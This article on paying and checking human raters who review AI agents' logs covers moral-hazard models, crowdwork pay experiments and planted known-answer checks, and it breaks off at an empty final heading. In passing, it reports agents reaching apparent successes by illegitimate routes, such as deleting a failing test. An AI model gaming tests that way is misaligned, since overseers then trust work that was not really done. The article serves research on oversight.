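# Designing pay and reputation for human raters of long-horizon AI oversight

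## What raters do and why careful work is hard to pay for

A rater is a person paid to judge the work of an artificial intelligence (AI) system. AI developers need raters because no automatic test exists for much of what their systems produce. A computer can check whether a program runs, but not whether a financial analysis is good. Developers use raters' verdicts to train new systems, to measure what a system can do and how it behaves, and to monitor systems already in use.

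Good judging is slow, and the employer sees the verdict but not how carefully the rater reached it. A rater who reads a long log line by line may tick the same box as one who only glances at the last page. This has always made careful rating hard to pay for, and it gets harder as AI systems take on longer tasks.

### What raters judge

In the simplest job, the rater reads two replies to the same question and picks the better one. The developer collects many such choices, trains a second model to predict them, and uses its predictions as the reward in training the AI system, which learns to produce what raters preferred. It also learns the mistakes that raters make consistently. *Cognitive Science*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, lists limited attention as a source of such mistakes, along with reasoning flaws and cognitive biases.

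Other raters judge finished work, such as a report or a piece of advertising copy, usually against written criteria that someone has to draft first. A Chinese-language feature, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), follows a writer called Katya (a pseudonym), who wrote sample requests, ideal answers and detailed standards for judging them. Each task took her several hours, and other workers then reviewed the result. On her next project, she assessed chatbot conversations for tone and for how well the chatbot followed instructions. Journalists do similar work. Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes it as essentially editorial, a matter of judging whether text is clear and accurate.

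The slowest job is reviewing a record, which is the full log and product of an AI agent's work on one task. An agent is a system that takes many steps by itself, such as searching files, running programs and correcting its own errors. The log matters because an agent can reach a good-looking result by a route nobody wanted. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, encounters this problem when it scores agents automatically. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its staff and software flag suspicious runs, and several people then check them. On tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary account of METR's findings.

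Raters also review records from systems in everyday use. UK AISI expects automated filters to check these records first, with a person confirming any costly response. That person may then see a stream of records that are almost all fine. In this and the other kinds of rating work, the rater may have an AI assistant, a model that flags suspected faults or proposes a verdict.

### What long tasks change

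The most widely quoted measure of task length is METR's. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the working time of a human expert, at which METR's fitted curve gives the system an even chance of success. The horizon measures difficulty rather than running time, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks of about one human working week by November 2026. The same account puts the doubling time at 3.6 months.

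METR attaches strong cautions to these numbers. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and Lee quotes a METR researcher who called the measurement "extremely noisy". In May 2026 METR added a notice that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. It has since added much longer tasks, but the full title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), ends with "and are getting harder to measure". The earlier tasks are also tidier than most paid work. They come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, they state clearly what counts as success, and their lengths are based on how long a newcomer would take rather than someone who knows the project.

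Human judgement matters most for work that is hard to score automatically. METR found that agents' performance dropped substantially when it scored their work as a whole instead of by algorithm. The November update included tasks that call for judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's staff also found that none of the evaluations the models designed were useful. This gap may not last, but for now a developer cannot simply hand the rating of open-ended work to another model.

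Longer tasks take longer to rate, so each rater produces fewer verdicts. A rater comparing short answers can produce many verdicts in a day, and a colleague can repeat any of them in minutes. Reviewing the record of a week-long task may take hours for a single verdict, and a second opinion takes just as long. A flaw in a program can also go unnoticed until another part of the software depends on it, by which time the rater who approved the record may have moved to another project or left. The employer therefore has little evidence for telling careful raters from careless ones.

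### Who does the work, and for what pay

In 2025 and 2026, a few intermediaries hired many of the specialists who do this work. Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) names Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing, which recruit bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors for AI developers. Axios' *New gig alert* (2025) adds that OpenAI was reportedly working with music students and former investment bankers. Mercor is the best documented of these firms. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, reprinted from the Wall Street Journal, reports that Mercor took on more than 30,000 contractors in 2025 and that its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic.

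Hourly rates vary widely. In Mint's article, they range from up to $45 for a video editor's job to as much as $250 for dermatologists. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters advertising $400 for civil rights attorneys. The rates for dermatologists and attorneys are at the high end of the market. A Swedish article, Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, gives Mercor's own average as $111 but the average for AI trainers generally as $31, with simple tasks at $12 to $25. It also repeats workers' accounts of pay near 3 euros. In December 2026, *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, from the job board AITraining.jobs, put the median of 3,262 advertised rates at $50 an hour. All these figures cover AI training work broadly, including writing examples, so they are not rates for reviewing long records in particular.

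An hourly rate is also a poor guide to income, because the hours are irregular. *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times article carried by the Star, reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That is about $133 each, or little more than an hour's work at the firm's average rate. Some people do much more. A former automotive journalist told the Wall Street Journal that he spent 20 to 30 hours a week critiquing AI-written news articles. Projects can last weeks or months, but they can also stop abruptly, as Katya's first one did after two days. *I Work in Hollywood*, an essay by a television worker, describes a project that was planned for 20 hours a week over two months but lasted two weeks at 10 hours a week.

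The same reporting shows that employers already worry about effort. Mercor makes its contractors install time-tracking software, partly to stop them from using AI to critique AI, and a spokeswoman told the Journal that the firm had caught some doing so. Such software can show that someone was at the keyboard, but it is much weaker evidence that they were thinking. Josh Dzieza, in a feature for The Verge quoted by Longreads, describes a "mysterious recipe of productivity metrics" that workers must satisfy on each platform. If those metrics reward speed, they discourage careful review.

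### An invented example

The example below uses one invented employer to make the arithmetic easier to follow. None of its figures come from a study.

| Feature | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Workforce | 40 raters for 12 months |
| Pay | $60 an hour for 160 hours a month, or $9,600 |
| Workload | 40 records a month for each rater |
| Careful review | 3 hours; catches 70% of serious faults |
| Skim | 30 minutes; catches 10% of serious faults |
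| Serious faults | Present in 4% of records |
| AI assistant, where there is one | Flags 90% of faults; the same 70% and 10% apply to those it misses |

The $60 rate is a little above the job board's median. A year of steady full-time work is much more generous than what the press describes, and a company that wants careful long reviews may have to offer something similar.

Without an AI assistant, the forty raters review 19,200 records in the year, of which 768 contain a serious fault. They catch about 538 of these if everyone works carefully and about 77 if everyone skims, and the wage bill is $4.6 million either way.

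A careful rater spends 120 of the 160 monthly hours on reviews, which leaves 40 for instructions, write-ups and meetings. A rater who skims saves two and a half hours on each record, worth $150 at the rater's wage. Over a month, that adds up to 100 hours, worth $6,000. The rater can use those hours for a second job or free time while still being paid for them.

### A model with two levels of effort

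Economists call this problem moral hazard: a worker whose effort nobody can see may gain by working less carefully than agreed. The simplest model gives the rater two choices, to review carefully or to skim. Careful work costs the rater an extra amount *c* in time and trouble. The employer cannot observe the choice, but it can observe some result connected with it and pay a bonus *b* when the result is good. Call the chance of a good result *p* after a careful review and *q* after a skim. With a fixed wage *w*, the rater can expect

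careful review: *w* + *pb* − *c*

skim: *w* + *qb*

The careful review is at least as attractive when *b*(*p* − *q*) ≥ *c*, meaning that the bonus times the increase in the chance of earning it is at least the cost of the extra effort. The wage *w* drops out because the rater receives it either way. A higher hourly rate may attract better people and make them want to keep the job, but in this model it gives them no additional reason to review today's record carefully.

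Suppose every record contained one serious fault and the employer could verify whether the rater had found it. A careful review would raise the chance of finding it from 10% to 70%, and the extra effort would cost the rater $150. Because that effort adds 60 percentage points to the chance of earning the bonus, the bonus must be at least $150 divided by 0.6, or $250.

In theory, the employer could get the same effect without raising average pay by giving the rater $75 for every fault found and charging $175 for every fault missed. The difference between finding and missing a fault is still $250. A careful rater gains $52.50 on average from the faults found and loses the same amount on the faults missed, so the scheme costs the employer nothing. A skimmer loses $150 on average, exactly the value of the time saved.

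Real employers can seldom do this because of limited liability, which means that a worker can usually lose no more than the pay not yet handed over. Few people would sign a contract that could charge them almost three hours' wages for a single missed fault, and many would have no savings to pay with. An employer that can only add to pay must offer the whole $250 as a bonus. A careful rater then earns an average of $175 a record on top of wages that already cover their time.

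Risk aversion raises the price of careful work further. Most people prefer a steady income to a gamble with the same average, and even a careful rater in this example misses three faults in ten. Raters who need the money for rent will want extra pay to accept that uncertainty, or will go elsewhere. Employers can reduce the risk by moving toward a flat wage, but this also weakens the reason to take care. No choice of *b* removes this conflict. It eases only when the employer finds a result that better distinguishes careful work from skimming.

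In long records, it is hard to find a result that depends much on the rater's care. In the example, 96 of every 100 records have no serious fault, and a careful rater and a skimmer may give the same verdict on those. If care raises the chance of a good result by half as much, the bonus needed to encourage it doubles. An AI assistant that catches nearly every fault can leave care with almost no effect on that chance, which researchers call incentive collapse.

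Luck also matters more than it would over thousands of short verdicts. If faults fall at random, a rater's 40 monthly records contain 1.6 faults on average, and about one month in five has none. A careful rater will catch nothing in 32% of months, and a skimmer in 85%. Suppose half of the forty raters skim and the company dismisses everyone who catches nothing in the first month. It would dismiss about 17 of the 20 skimmers and 6 of the 20 careful raters. A full year would distinguish the two groups much better, with about 13 catches for a careful rater and 2 for a skimmer. But the company would have spent most of its budget by then, and it would still need to know which reported faults were real.

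The model leaves out the pride people take in their work and the enjoyment some raters evidently get from it. The automotive journalist told the Journal that the work was challenging and had improved his own writing. For him, the cost of care may be well below $150, while for a rater who has already read logs for six hours it may be higher. Effort also has more than two levels, and a tired rater can drift from one to another without deciding to. Even with these complications, in our example and outside it, the bonus still depends on how much a rater's care changes something the employer can see.

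Direct evidence on how to pay raters over months is thin. Press reports of rates, hours and grievances help in setting a wage, but they do not compare raters' accuracy under different pay plans. UK AISI's alignment team lists the design of the human judging that determines training rewards as an open problem, and the institute is still looking for ways to keep auditors attentive when almost everything they see is fine. Much of the available evidence therefore comes from short annotation tasks, such as labelling images or sentences, and from other inspection jobs, such as screening baggage. An annotation experiment that lasts an afternoon cannot establish whether a bonus still works in the eighth month, and a baggage screener spends seconds on each bag rather than the hours that judging long-horizon work can take.

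## Choosing whether to pay for hours, records or faults found

An employer can pay raters per hour worked, per record finished or per fault found, and can set the rates so that a careful rater earns the same income under each plan. The plans differ in how much a rater gains by skimming and in the other ways a rater can earn more.

### The same wage in three forms

The invented company pays $60 an hour and a careful review takes three hours, so a flat $180 per record would leave a careful rater's earnings unchanged. A skimmer who finishes a record in half an hour would earn $360 an hour. With no limit on volume, the skimmer could review 240 records in the month's 120 review hours, compared with a careful rater's 40, and collect $43,200. Those 240 records would contain 9.6 serious faults on average, of which the skimmer would find about one. The company would pay about $45,000 for each fault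 found by skimming, compared with about $6,400 for each found by careful review.

Hourly pay removes the reward for speed, but it does not by itself make raters careful. A rater who reads for thirty minutes and reports three hours also collects $180 for half an hour's work. This rater has to lie about the time, though, while a skimmer on per-record pay may break no rule at all. Time-tracking software, which Mercor requires, also makes the saved hours less useful because the rater has to stay at the keyboard. If that idle time is worth only $10 an hour to the rater, skimming gains them $25 a record instead of $150. But hourly pay also removes the reward for getting better at the job. A slow rater costs more per record than a quick one who is just as accurate, so the company has to judge for itself how long a review should take.

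A rater paid only per fault would need a bounty of about $6,429 for each one to average $60 an hour, because a careful review finds a serious fault in only 2.8% of records.

| Pay plan | Careful rater, per hour worked | Skimmer, per hour worked |
|---|---|---|
| $60 an hour, if the company can verify the hours | $60 | $60 |
| $180 a record | $60 | $360 |
| $6,429 a fault | $60 on average | $51 on average |

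Only the bounty pays careful raters more per hour than skimmers, and the margin is small. Income from it is also very uneven, since a careful rater would earn nothing in about one month in three. Adding a bounty to an hourly wage would prevent months without income, but the bounty would have to be almost as large as one paid alone. Care raises the chance of finding a fault in any one record by only 2.4 percentage points, so the bounty would have to be $6,250 ($150 divided by 0.024).

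### How a bounty invites false alarms

These calculations assume that the company pays only for real faults, but whoever checks the reports will sometimes be wrong. Suppose a doubtful report takes ten minutes to write, worth $10 at the rater's wage, and the company wrongly accepts 5% of such reports. Filing one earns the rater 5% of the bounty on average, so filing is worthwhile whenever the bounty is above $200. That includes the $250 bonus that was enough to pay for care when every record contained a fault.

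At a bounty of $6,429, each invented fault brings in an average of $321 for ten minutes' work, so a rater who did nothing else would make more than $1,900 an hour. To remove the temptation, the company would have to cut its rate of wrong acceptances to about one in 640. It could instead charge raters roughly $328 for each rejected report, which would make a report with a 5% chance of acceptance break even. But raters would also pay the charge when the checker failed to recognise a real fault, and they would be less willing to report weak suspicions that are worth a second look. A bounty also pays nothing for correct verdicts on the 96% of records that have no serious fault.

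In *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*, Mao, Kamar and colleagues tested all three units of pay on a search task. They recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for short jobs, to look for planets in graphs of a star's brightness. A planet passing in front of the star causes a small dip, and workers drew a box around each dip they saw. The researchers added simulated dips to a quarter of the graphs so they could score the answers, but nobody's pay depended on accuracy. They randomly assigned 356 workers to the three plans and set the rates so that average earnings were close to $5 an hour in each.

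| Pay | Seconds per graph | Boxes per graph | Boxes that were correct | Dips found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 cents a minute | 34.7 | 1.35 | 71.3% | 49.7% |
| 3.31 cents a graph | 21.4 | 1.38 | 66.0% | 45.4% |
| 1.97 cents a box | 28.0 | 1.90 | 63.5% | 48.5% |

Workers on per-graph pay were the fastest and missed the most dips. Workers on per-box pay drew about 40% more boxes than those on hourly pay and were wrong more often. On the hardest graphs, however, they and a comparison group of unpaid volunteers found the largest share of dips. Paying per fault found may therefore have some use when a missed fault is much worse than a false alarm. Hourly pay gave the most accurate boxes, but at the speeds these workers reached, it cost about 4.6 cents a graph, compared with 3.3 cents for per-graph pay.

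The differences are smaller than pure self-interest would predict. Workers on per-box pay could have covered every graph with boxes, but few seem to have tried. Part of the reason is that they feared the employer would reject bad work, which would cost them their pay and damage their approval rating on the site. The sessions also lasted an hour at most, which gave workers little time to learn how to exploit the pay scheme. Mao and colleagues imposed limits too: at least five seconds on each graph, at most eight boxes, and an end to the session after three idle minutes. An employer that moved to pay per record or per fault without similar limits should expect worse results.

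### Why paying for volume draws effort from care

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) give the standard explanation in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, an economic model of jobs with more than one duty. Their leading example is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics of such schemes feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing, which the tests did not measure. Similarly, a rater's volume of work is measured but their care is not.

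In a simple version of the model, a rater divides attention between care, *a*, and volume, *v*. The employer pays a fixed wage *w* plus a rate *s* for each unit of volume. The rater's cost depends only on total attention, so the rater's net gain is

*w* + *sv* − *C*(*a* + *v*)

If the rater moves one unit of attention from care to volume, total attention is the same, so the work is no harder, but pay rises by *s*. Each further unit moved has the same effect, so if *s* is even slightly above zero, the rater keeps going until no attention is left for care. If *s* is zero, the rater gains nothing by favouring volume and is willing to divide the time as the employer instructs.

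Holmstrom and Milgrom then suppose that the work is worthless without the unmeasured duty. In that case the best contract is a fixed wage with no reward for the measured duty, even if the worker does not mind risk. The result is extreme because the model treats the two duties as perfect substitutes in the worker's mind. In a more general version, the best rate is

*s* = (*B*ᵥ − *kB*ₐ) / (1 + *R*)

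Here *B*ᵥ is the value to the employer of one more unit of volume, *B*ₐ is the value of one more unit of care, and *k* is the amount of care lost for each unit of volume gained. *R* grows with the worker's dislike of risk and with the noise in the measurement. Suppose an extra record is worth $200 to the employer but displaces care worth $250. The best rate is then below zero, so the employer should discourage speed. If care rose with volume, so that *k* was negative, paying for volume would be a good idea.

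The argument depends on the model's assumption that workers will put in some effort without extra reward, because up to a point they enjoy the work or at least do not mind it. With hourly pay, conscientious raters no longer lose money by being slow, but raters who would always prefer free time still have no reason to work harder.

### When to pay by the hour and cap the volume

Hourly pay with a cap on volume suits work where missed faults do serious harm, the employer cannot check most verdicts, and raters are willing to be careful if they don't lose money by it. Reviewing long records often meets the first two conditions, and good hiring can help with the third. The company in our example could pay $60 an hour and assign each rater at most 40 records a month, with extra time for unusually long ones. Setting a minimum number of records would be riskier, because a rater who falls behind can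 catch up only by skimming.

The cap matters even if the company later adds a bonus for faults found. Without a cap, a rater paid $180 a record can spend three hours on one careful review or on six skims, and the skims pay $900 more. The six skims together also find almost as many faults, an average of 0.024 against 0.028 for the careful review. The bonus would have to reach $225,000 per fault for the careful review to pay as much. With a cap, skimming saves only time, and the required bonus falls to the $6,250 calculated earlier. That is still far too much for an ordinary bonus, which is one reason to tie bonuses to planted checks instead of to the faults that happen to turn up.

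Per-record pay makes more sense where employers soon discover poor work. Mao and colleagues cite the economist Edward Lazear's study of Safelite, a company that fits car windscreens, which became 44% more productive when it switched from hourly wages to piece rates. Safelite also had a policy that discouraged careless fitting. Employers can discover poor work quickly in some rating tasks too. If two people can score a short answer against clear criteria in a minute, the employer can afford to have a second person score many of the answers and to pay for each verdict.

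Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest dividing jobs according to how easily the employer can measure the work. A company could pay one group per item to check that records are complete and files open, and another group by the hour to judge the work itself. Someone who did both jobs would be tempted to hurry through the judging to get back to the checks paid per item.

Remote work weakens the case for hourly pay. An employer can protect a duty it cannot measure by limiting what else people do during working hours, and Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that such limits matter most when performance is hard to measure. These limits are difficult to enforce in someone's home, so their model predicts that home workers should depend more on performance pay. Many raters work from home, and some hold other jobs. Their employer cannot measure their care well or exert much control over their time, and hourly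 pay alone cannot make up for both.

### When bonuses improved online work

In 2009, Mason and Watts reported two Mechanical Turk experiments in which higher pay increased the amount of work people did but not its quality. One task, described in The Pennsylvania Gazette, was to put jumbled traffic-camera pictures in order. Quality did improve under a quota, where workers earned money only when they completed a whole bundle of tasks. They did better work for less pay than workers on a piece rate. A monthly wage for a fixed set of 40 records is closer to that quota than to a price per record, although the experiment involved much shorter work.

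*Designing incentives for inexpert raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared 14 financial and social incentives on a task similar to rating, in which people answered questions about content. Most had weak effects. Accuracy improved when a scheme combined money with asking workers to think about how others would answer, an idea related to peer scoring.

*Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) examines why bonuses worked in some studies and not in others. In the main experiment, 1,000 workers looked for spelling errors in an article of 500 to 700 words, into which the researchers had inserted 20. Everyone was offered 50 cents. Some workers also received an unconditional extra dollar, and others could earn the dollar by finding at least 75% of the errors that other workers found. When the employer could reject poor work, as is usual, workers offered the conditional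 bonus found 1.3 more errors on average than those offered only the 50 cents. The unconditional dollar had about the same effect, but total pay was $1.50 a worker, compared with 97 cents under the conditional bonus.

In further trials, thresholds of 25% and 75% produced similar gains, though the evidence for 25% was weaker. Asking workers to find everything the others had found brought no clear improvement, perhaps because some gave up. A bonus of 5 cents had little or no effect, and for bonuses up to a dollar, each additional dollar was associated with 1.4 more errors found. Ho and colleagues think the small size of the bonuses explains the weak results of Shaw and colleagues, who offered only 3 cents for accuracy on a base of 30 cents.

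They then tried the dollar bonus on other tasks. It helped people spot differences between pairs of pictures, but it had no significant effect on overall accuracy when 220 workers copied out handwriting or when 400 transcribed short recordings of heavily accented speech. The handwriting workers were already 95% accurate without a bonus, so they had little room to improve. Accuracy on the recordings was only 75%, but those workers seem to have reached the limit of what they could understand.

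The time people spent on each task fits this explanation. Among workers without a bonus, each additional minute was associated with 0.42 more spelling errors found and 0.17 more correct answers about the pictures. In the two transcription tasks, people who spent longer did no better. Ho and colleagues conclude that a bonus can improve quality only if the task is effort-responsive, meaning that people can do it better by trying harder. They cite Camerer and Hogarth's review of 74 papers on laboratory experiments, which reached a similar conclusion.

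The comparison covers only four tasks, and people who choose to spend longer may also be more capable, so it does not prove that effort made the difference. The tasks were also short, averaging under nine minutes.

Still, the distinction is useful for long records. The large gain from careful reading in our example may be realistic when an agent deleted a failing test and left a trace in the log. It is much less realistic for a subtle error in a proof, which a rater without the right training could miss after six hours as easily as after one. Ho and colleagues recommend a small pilot at fixed pay to see whether people who take longer do better. An employer could improve on this by assigning time at random, for example giving some raters one hour and others three for the same records with known faults. If the extra hours do not help, a bonus for using them will not help either, and the employer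 should look for better-qualified raters or provide better tools.

### How much to pay

The level of pay affects who takes the job, whatever form the pay takes. When Ho and colleagues compared a 50-cent task with a $1.50 one, they recruited people first and then showed each person only one offer, because most workers would have chosen the $1.50 task if both had been posted. For a company hiring specialists, the main purpose of a high rate is to attract qualified people. An offer of $60 an hour will attract few attorneys who can get $400 elsewhere, and no bonus plan will help a rater who cannot understand the contract under review. But a high rate also attracts people who skim, so the company needs to test applicants too.

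The evidence is less clear on whether higher pay makes the same people work harder. Mason and Watts found that it did not, and suggested that people who earned more came to think their work was worth more, so they felt no better rewarded. Ho and colleagues found that their unconditional dollar did make people work harder, which they attribute to workers never regarding the payment as certain. When the researchers promised to pay anyone who found at least one error, workers with no bonus found 1.5 fewer errors, and those with the unconditional dollar found 1.3 fewer.

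If rejected work goes unpaid, the wage affects effort in the simple model. Suppose a rater believes that skimming raises the chance of rejection by 10 percentage points. Skimming then adds $18 to their expected loss on a $180 payment, and $36 on a $360 payment. The effect depends on raters believing they could lose the money, as does the related practice of paying above the market so that people want to keep the job.

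Changes in pay may matter more than the amount. *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* (Yin, Chen and Sun, 2013) found that larger bonuses did not by themselves improve quality or effort. But when workers did two similar tasks in a row, quality and effort rose if the second bonus was larger than the first and fell if it was smaller. Ho and colleagues point out that every group in that study received a bonus of at least four times the base pay, so even the smallest may have been enough to get full effort. The result is still a reason not to launch with a generous bonus that the company plans to cut in the third month.

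An unexpected raise may improve work for a while. Ho and colleagues describe an experiment by Gilchrist and others on oDesk, a marketplace for longer jobs. In it, people hired at $3 an hour and then given a surprise raise to $4 did better work than people promised $4 from the start. Ho and colleagues found no such effect in their own picture task. The oDesk job lasted about three hours, which is closer to the length of a record review, but neither study can show whether such an effect would last until the next month's pay.

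Very small payments may also weaken people's other reasons for doing the job well. Ho and colleagues recount an experiment in which Gneezy and Rustichini gave students 50 questions from IQ tests. A large enough bonus for correct answers improved scores, but students offered a very small bonus did worse than students offered none. One explanation is that a token payment turns something people do out of pride or interest into a poorly paid transaction. Psychologists disagree about this, and the 5-cent bonus for proofreading did no visible harm.

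Raters have motives besides pay, and a small bonus could weaken them. Many of the planet-hunters stopped early because they worried that their work was not good enough, some out of fear of rejection and others because they wanted to give the employer good data. The unpaid volunteers were about as accurate overall as the paid workers, although they used a somewhat different interface and included some keen amateur astronomers. A company that pays $60 an hour and adds $5 for each fault found would risk weakening these motives for little gain. At that hourly rate, $5 covers only five minutes of extra reading, and a conscientious rater might conclude that the company thinks a fault is worth no more than that.

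## Checking raters against known answers

Paying raters a bonus for each fault they find has two weaknesses. Serious faults are rare, and someone must decide whether each reported fault is real. Known-answer checks, also called golden questions or gold standard questions, help with both. The employer mixes items whose correct verdict it already knows into the ordinary work, choosing how many each rater sees, and uses the results to estimate how carefully the rater treats everything else.

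### Building the checks and mixing them in

*How Many Workers to Ask?* (2014) reports that people usually create checks by hand, and that an employer needs several people's answers to be confident in the right one because any single worker can be wrong. Collecting several answers costs little for a short label, but for a long record it means two or three experts each spending hours on the same log.

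The fault can come from a real record whose error was discovered after the first review. Such faults are realistic, but they include only the kinds that somebody eventually noticed. The employer can also insert a fault into a clean record, but this is hard because the later steps must be consistent with it. If the edited record shows the agent deleting a failing test at step 40, a careful rater may notice that a file listing at step 200 still includes that test. It may be easier to rerun the agent with instructions that lead it into a particular mistake, then remove the instructions from the log.

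Some checks should contain no fault. *Swift Linked Data Miner* (2017) describes a crowdsourcing test of a data-mining program. The test mixed questions whose right answer was "yes" with others whose right answer was "no", so that nobody could pass by always giving the same answer. For long records, the employer should also ask the rater where the fault is. Otherwise, a rater who marks every record as faulty would catch every planted error without reading anything.

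The checks should arrive at unpredictable times and cover the range of ordinary work. In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021) studied tasks in which workers must find an unknown number of things in each item, such as every face in a photograph. Accuracy fell as the number of faces rose. A rater who is careful with a short log may likewise give up halfway through a long one, and an employer that plants faults only in short logs would miss this.

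Advice on the number of checks varies. *Swift Linked Data Miner* cites a recommendation that checks make up 10% to 20% of the items. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) warns that a few checks in a large batch do little good. The survey also quotes a rule of thumb from research on estimation tasks, such as guessing a product's price, that the number of checks should be the square root of the number of items the worker completes. For a rater who reviews 480 records a year, that gives about 22 checks.

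The employer then sets a pass mark, announces the bonus, scores the checks at the end of the period and pays. It should also retire used checks, because raters who see the same ones again when the pool is small can warn each other about them. If only one rater normally reviews each long record, two raters who find they have both seen the same one can tell it was probably a check. Sending some ordinary records to two raters removes that clue.

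### Why checks need clear answers and an ordinary appearance

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) derives two requirements for checks from a model of a company paying a rater. The right answer to a check must be nearly certain, and the check must look like the rest of the work.

A check needs an answer that is certain because raters can disagree honestly. If half of all careful people would prefer one reply and half the other, a rater's choice doesn't show whether they were careful. The check also needs to look like the other items because the company wants to know how the rater treats unchecked items. In the running example, a rater who could recognise the 24 checks among the year's 480 records could review those carefully, skim the other 456 and collect the same bonus as someone who had read everything.

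Liu and colleagues find suitable items with a reward model, which developers train on raters' choices to estimate the probability that people prefer the first of two replies. The company takes the pairs whose probabilities are furthest from one half, where the answer is most certain, and asks experts to filter them. On most of the six preference datasets they tried, the model's prediction matched the recorded human choice for more than 90% of the most certain tenth of pairs. The chosen items already look like ordinary work because they come from the same pool.

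They tested the idea with 90 people recruited on Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person saw nine pairs of chatbot replies and chose the safer reply in each. Two pairs were checks, and anyone who got both right received a bonus worth half the base payment. The instructions mentioned the bonus and said that the checks looked similar to the other questions. For 45 people, the checks were realistic pairs chosen by the method above. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added sentence telling them which reply to select, as many surveys do to catch inattentive respondents.

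| Type of check | Accuracy on the other seven pairs: people who passed | Accuracy on the other seven pairs: people who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The realistic checks were better at separating accurate raters from inaccurate ones. But the experiment had no group without checks, so it cannot show whether either kind made people more careful. The samples were small, and the seven other pairs also had fairly clear answers, unlike much of the work that developers most need people to judge.

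The selection method is also limited for long records because the items a model labels with the highest confidence are often the easiest, and a skimmer may get them right too. A useful planted fault is obvious once someone points it out but hard to find without reading the record. An employer therefore has to test its checks on people as well, for example by giving some experts thirty minutes and others three hours. If both groups find the fault, the check cannot distinguish careful review from skimming. If raters have an AI assistant, the assistant must also miss the fault for the check to be useful.

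### What 24 checks a year can detect

Suppose the invented company uses 5% of its records as checks and puts a serious fault in each. (It would add a few clean checks on top of these.) Each rater then sees 2 faulty checks a month, or 24 a year. A careful rater catches 70% of the faults and a skimmer catches 10%. The company also has to worry about a third kind of rater, who reviews two-thirds of the records carefully, skims the rest and catches half of the faults overall.

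A single month gives weak evidence. A careful rater misses both checks 9% of the time and a skimmer 81% of the time. If the company dismissed everyone who missed both, it would lose three or four of its 40 raters every month even if all of them were careful. Over a year, about two in three careful raters would miss both checks in at least one month.

Three months are enough to find most skimmers. In that time, a skimmer has an 89% chance of catching at most one of six checks, compared with 1.1% for a careful rater. The company could speak to anyone with that result and have a senior rater review more of their work. This would miss most people who take care two-thirds of the time, since only 11% of them score that low.

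The expected number of catches over the year is 16.8 for the careful rater, 12 for the one who catches half and 2.4 for the skimmer. The binomial distribution gives the exact chance of each total if the checks are equally hard and missing one does not affect the next.

| Pass mark out of 24 | Careful rater fails | Rater who catches half passes |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 3.1% | 41.9% |
| 14 | 7.4% | 27.1% |
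| 15 | 15.3% | 15.4% |
| 16 | 27.5% | 7.6% |

A skimmer has less than one chance in ten million of passing at any of these marks. A mark of 15 makes the other two errors almost equal, but would still deny the bonus to about 6 of 40 careful raters each year. A company that cares more about keeping good raters would choose 13 or 14.

More checks reduce both errors. With 48 checks a year and a pass mark of 30, about 10% of careful raters would fail and 6% of those who catch half would pass. With 96 a year, which is 20% of the work, and a pass mark of 60, the rates would be about 5% and 1%. In a simulation of 31 workers labelling 1,000 items, *Cheaper and Better* (2015) similarly found that every method of choosing good workers performed better as the number of checks rose from 3 to 45. However, the simulated workers had fixed reliability and did not adjust their effort to the test.

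### What realistic checks cost

If checks take up 5% of review time, the company pays each rater $4,320 a year for 72 hours of checks, or $172,800 for all 40 raters. At 20%, it pays $691,200 in total, and one-fifth of the review capacity produces no new verdicts.

Making the checks can cost much more, depending on how often the company reuses them. Suppose a realistic check takes 20 hours of expert time to build, at $100 an hour. If all 40 raters see the same 24 checks, the company spends $48,000. If every rater has a private set, it needs 960 checks and spends $1.92 million, more than 40% of the wage bill. Groups of ten raters who share checks but have little contact with each other would need 96 in all, costing $192,000. That may be a reasonable compromise, but sharing works only as long as raters don't discuss the checks with each other. Liu and colleagues recommend a few tens of checks,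 or up to a hundred, partly because collusion is easier against a small set.

Hettiachchi and colleagues describe a method by Oleson and others that uses software to generate checks for short tasks, which produced more checks without raising the cost of the job. An agent's log is harder to alter convincingly because later steps depend on earlier ones. A company could gradually build a stock of checks by keeping the record of every serious fault it confirms in ordinary work, removing dates and names, and giving the record to raters who have not seen it.

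### How large the bonus must be

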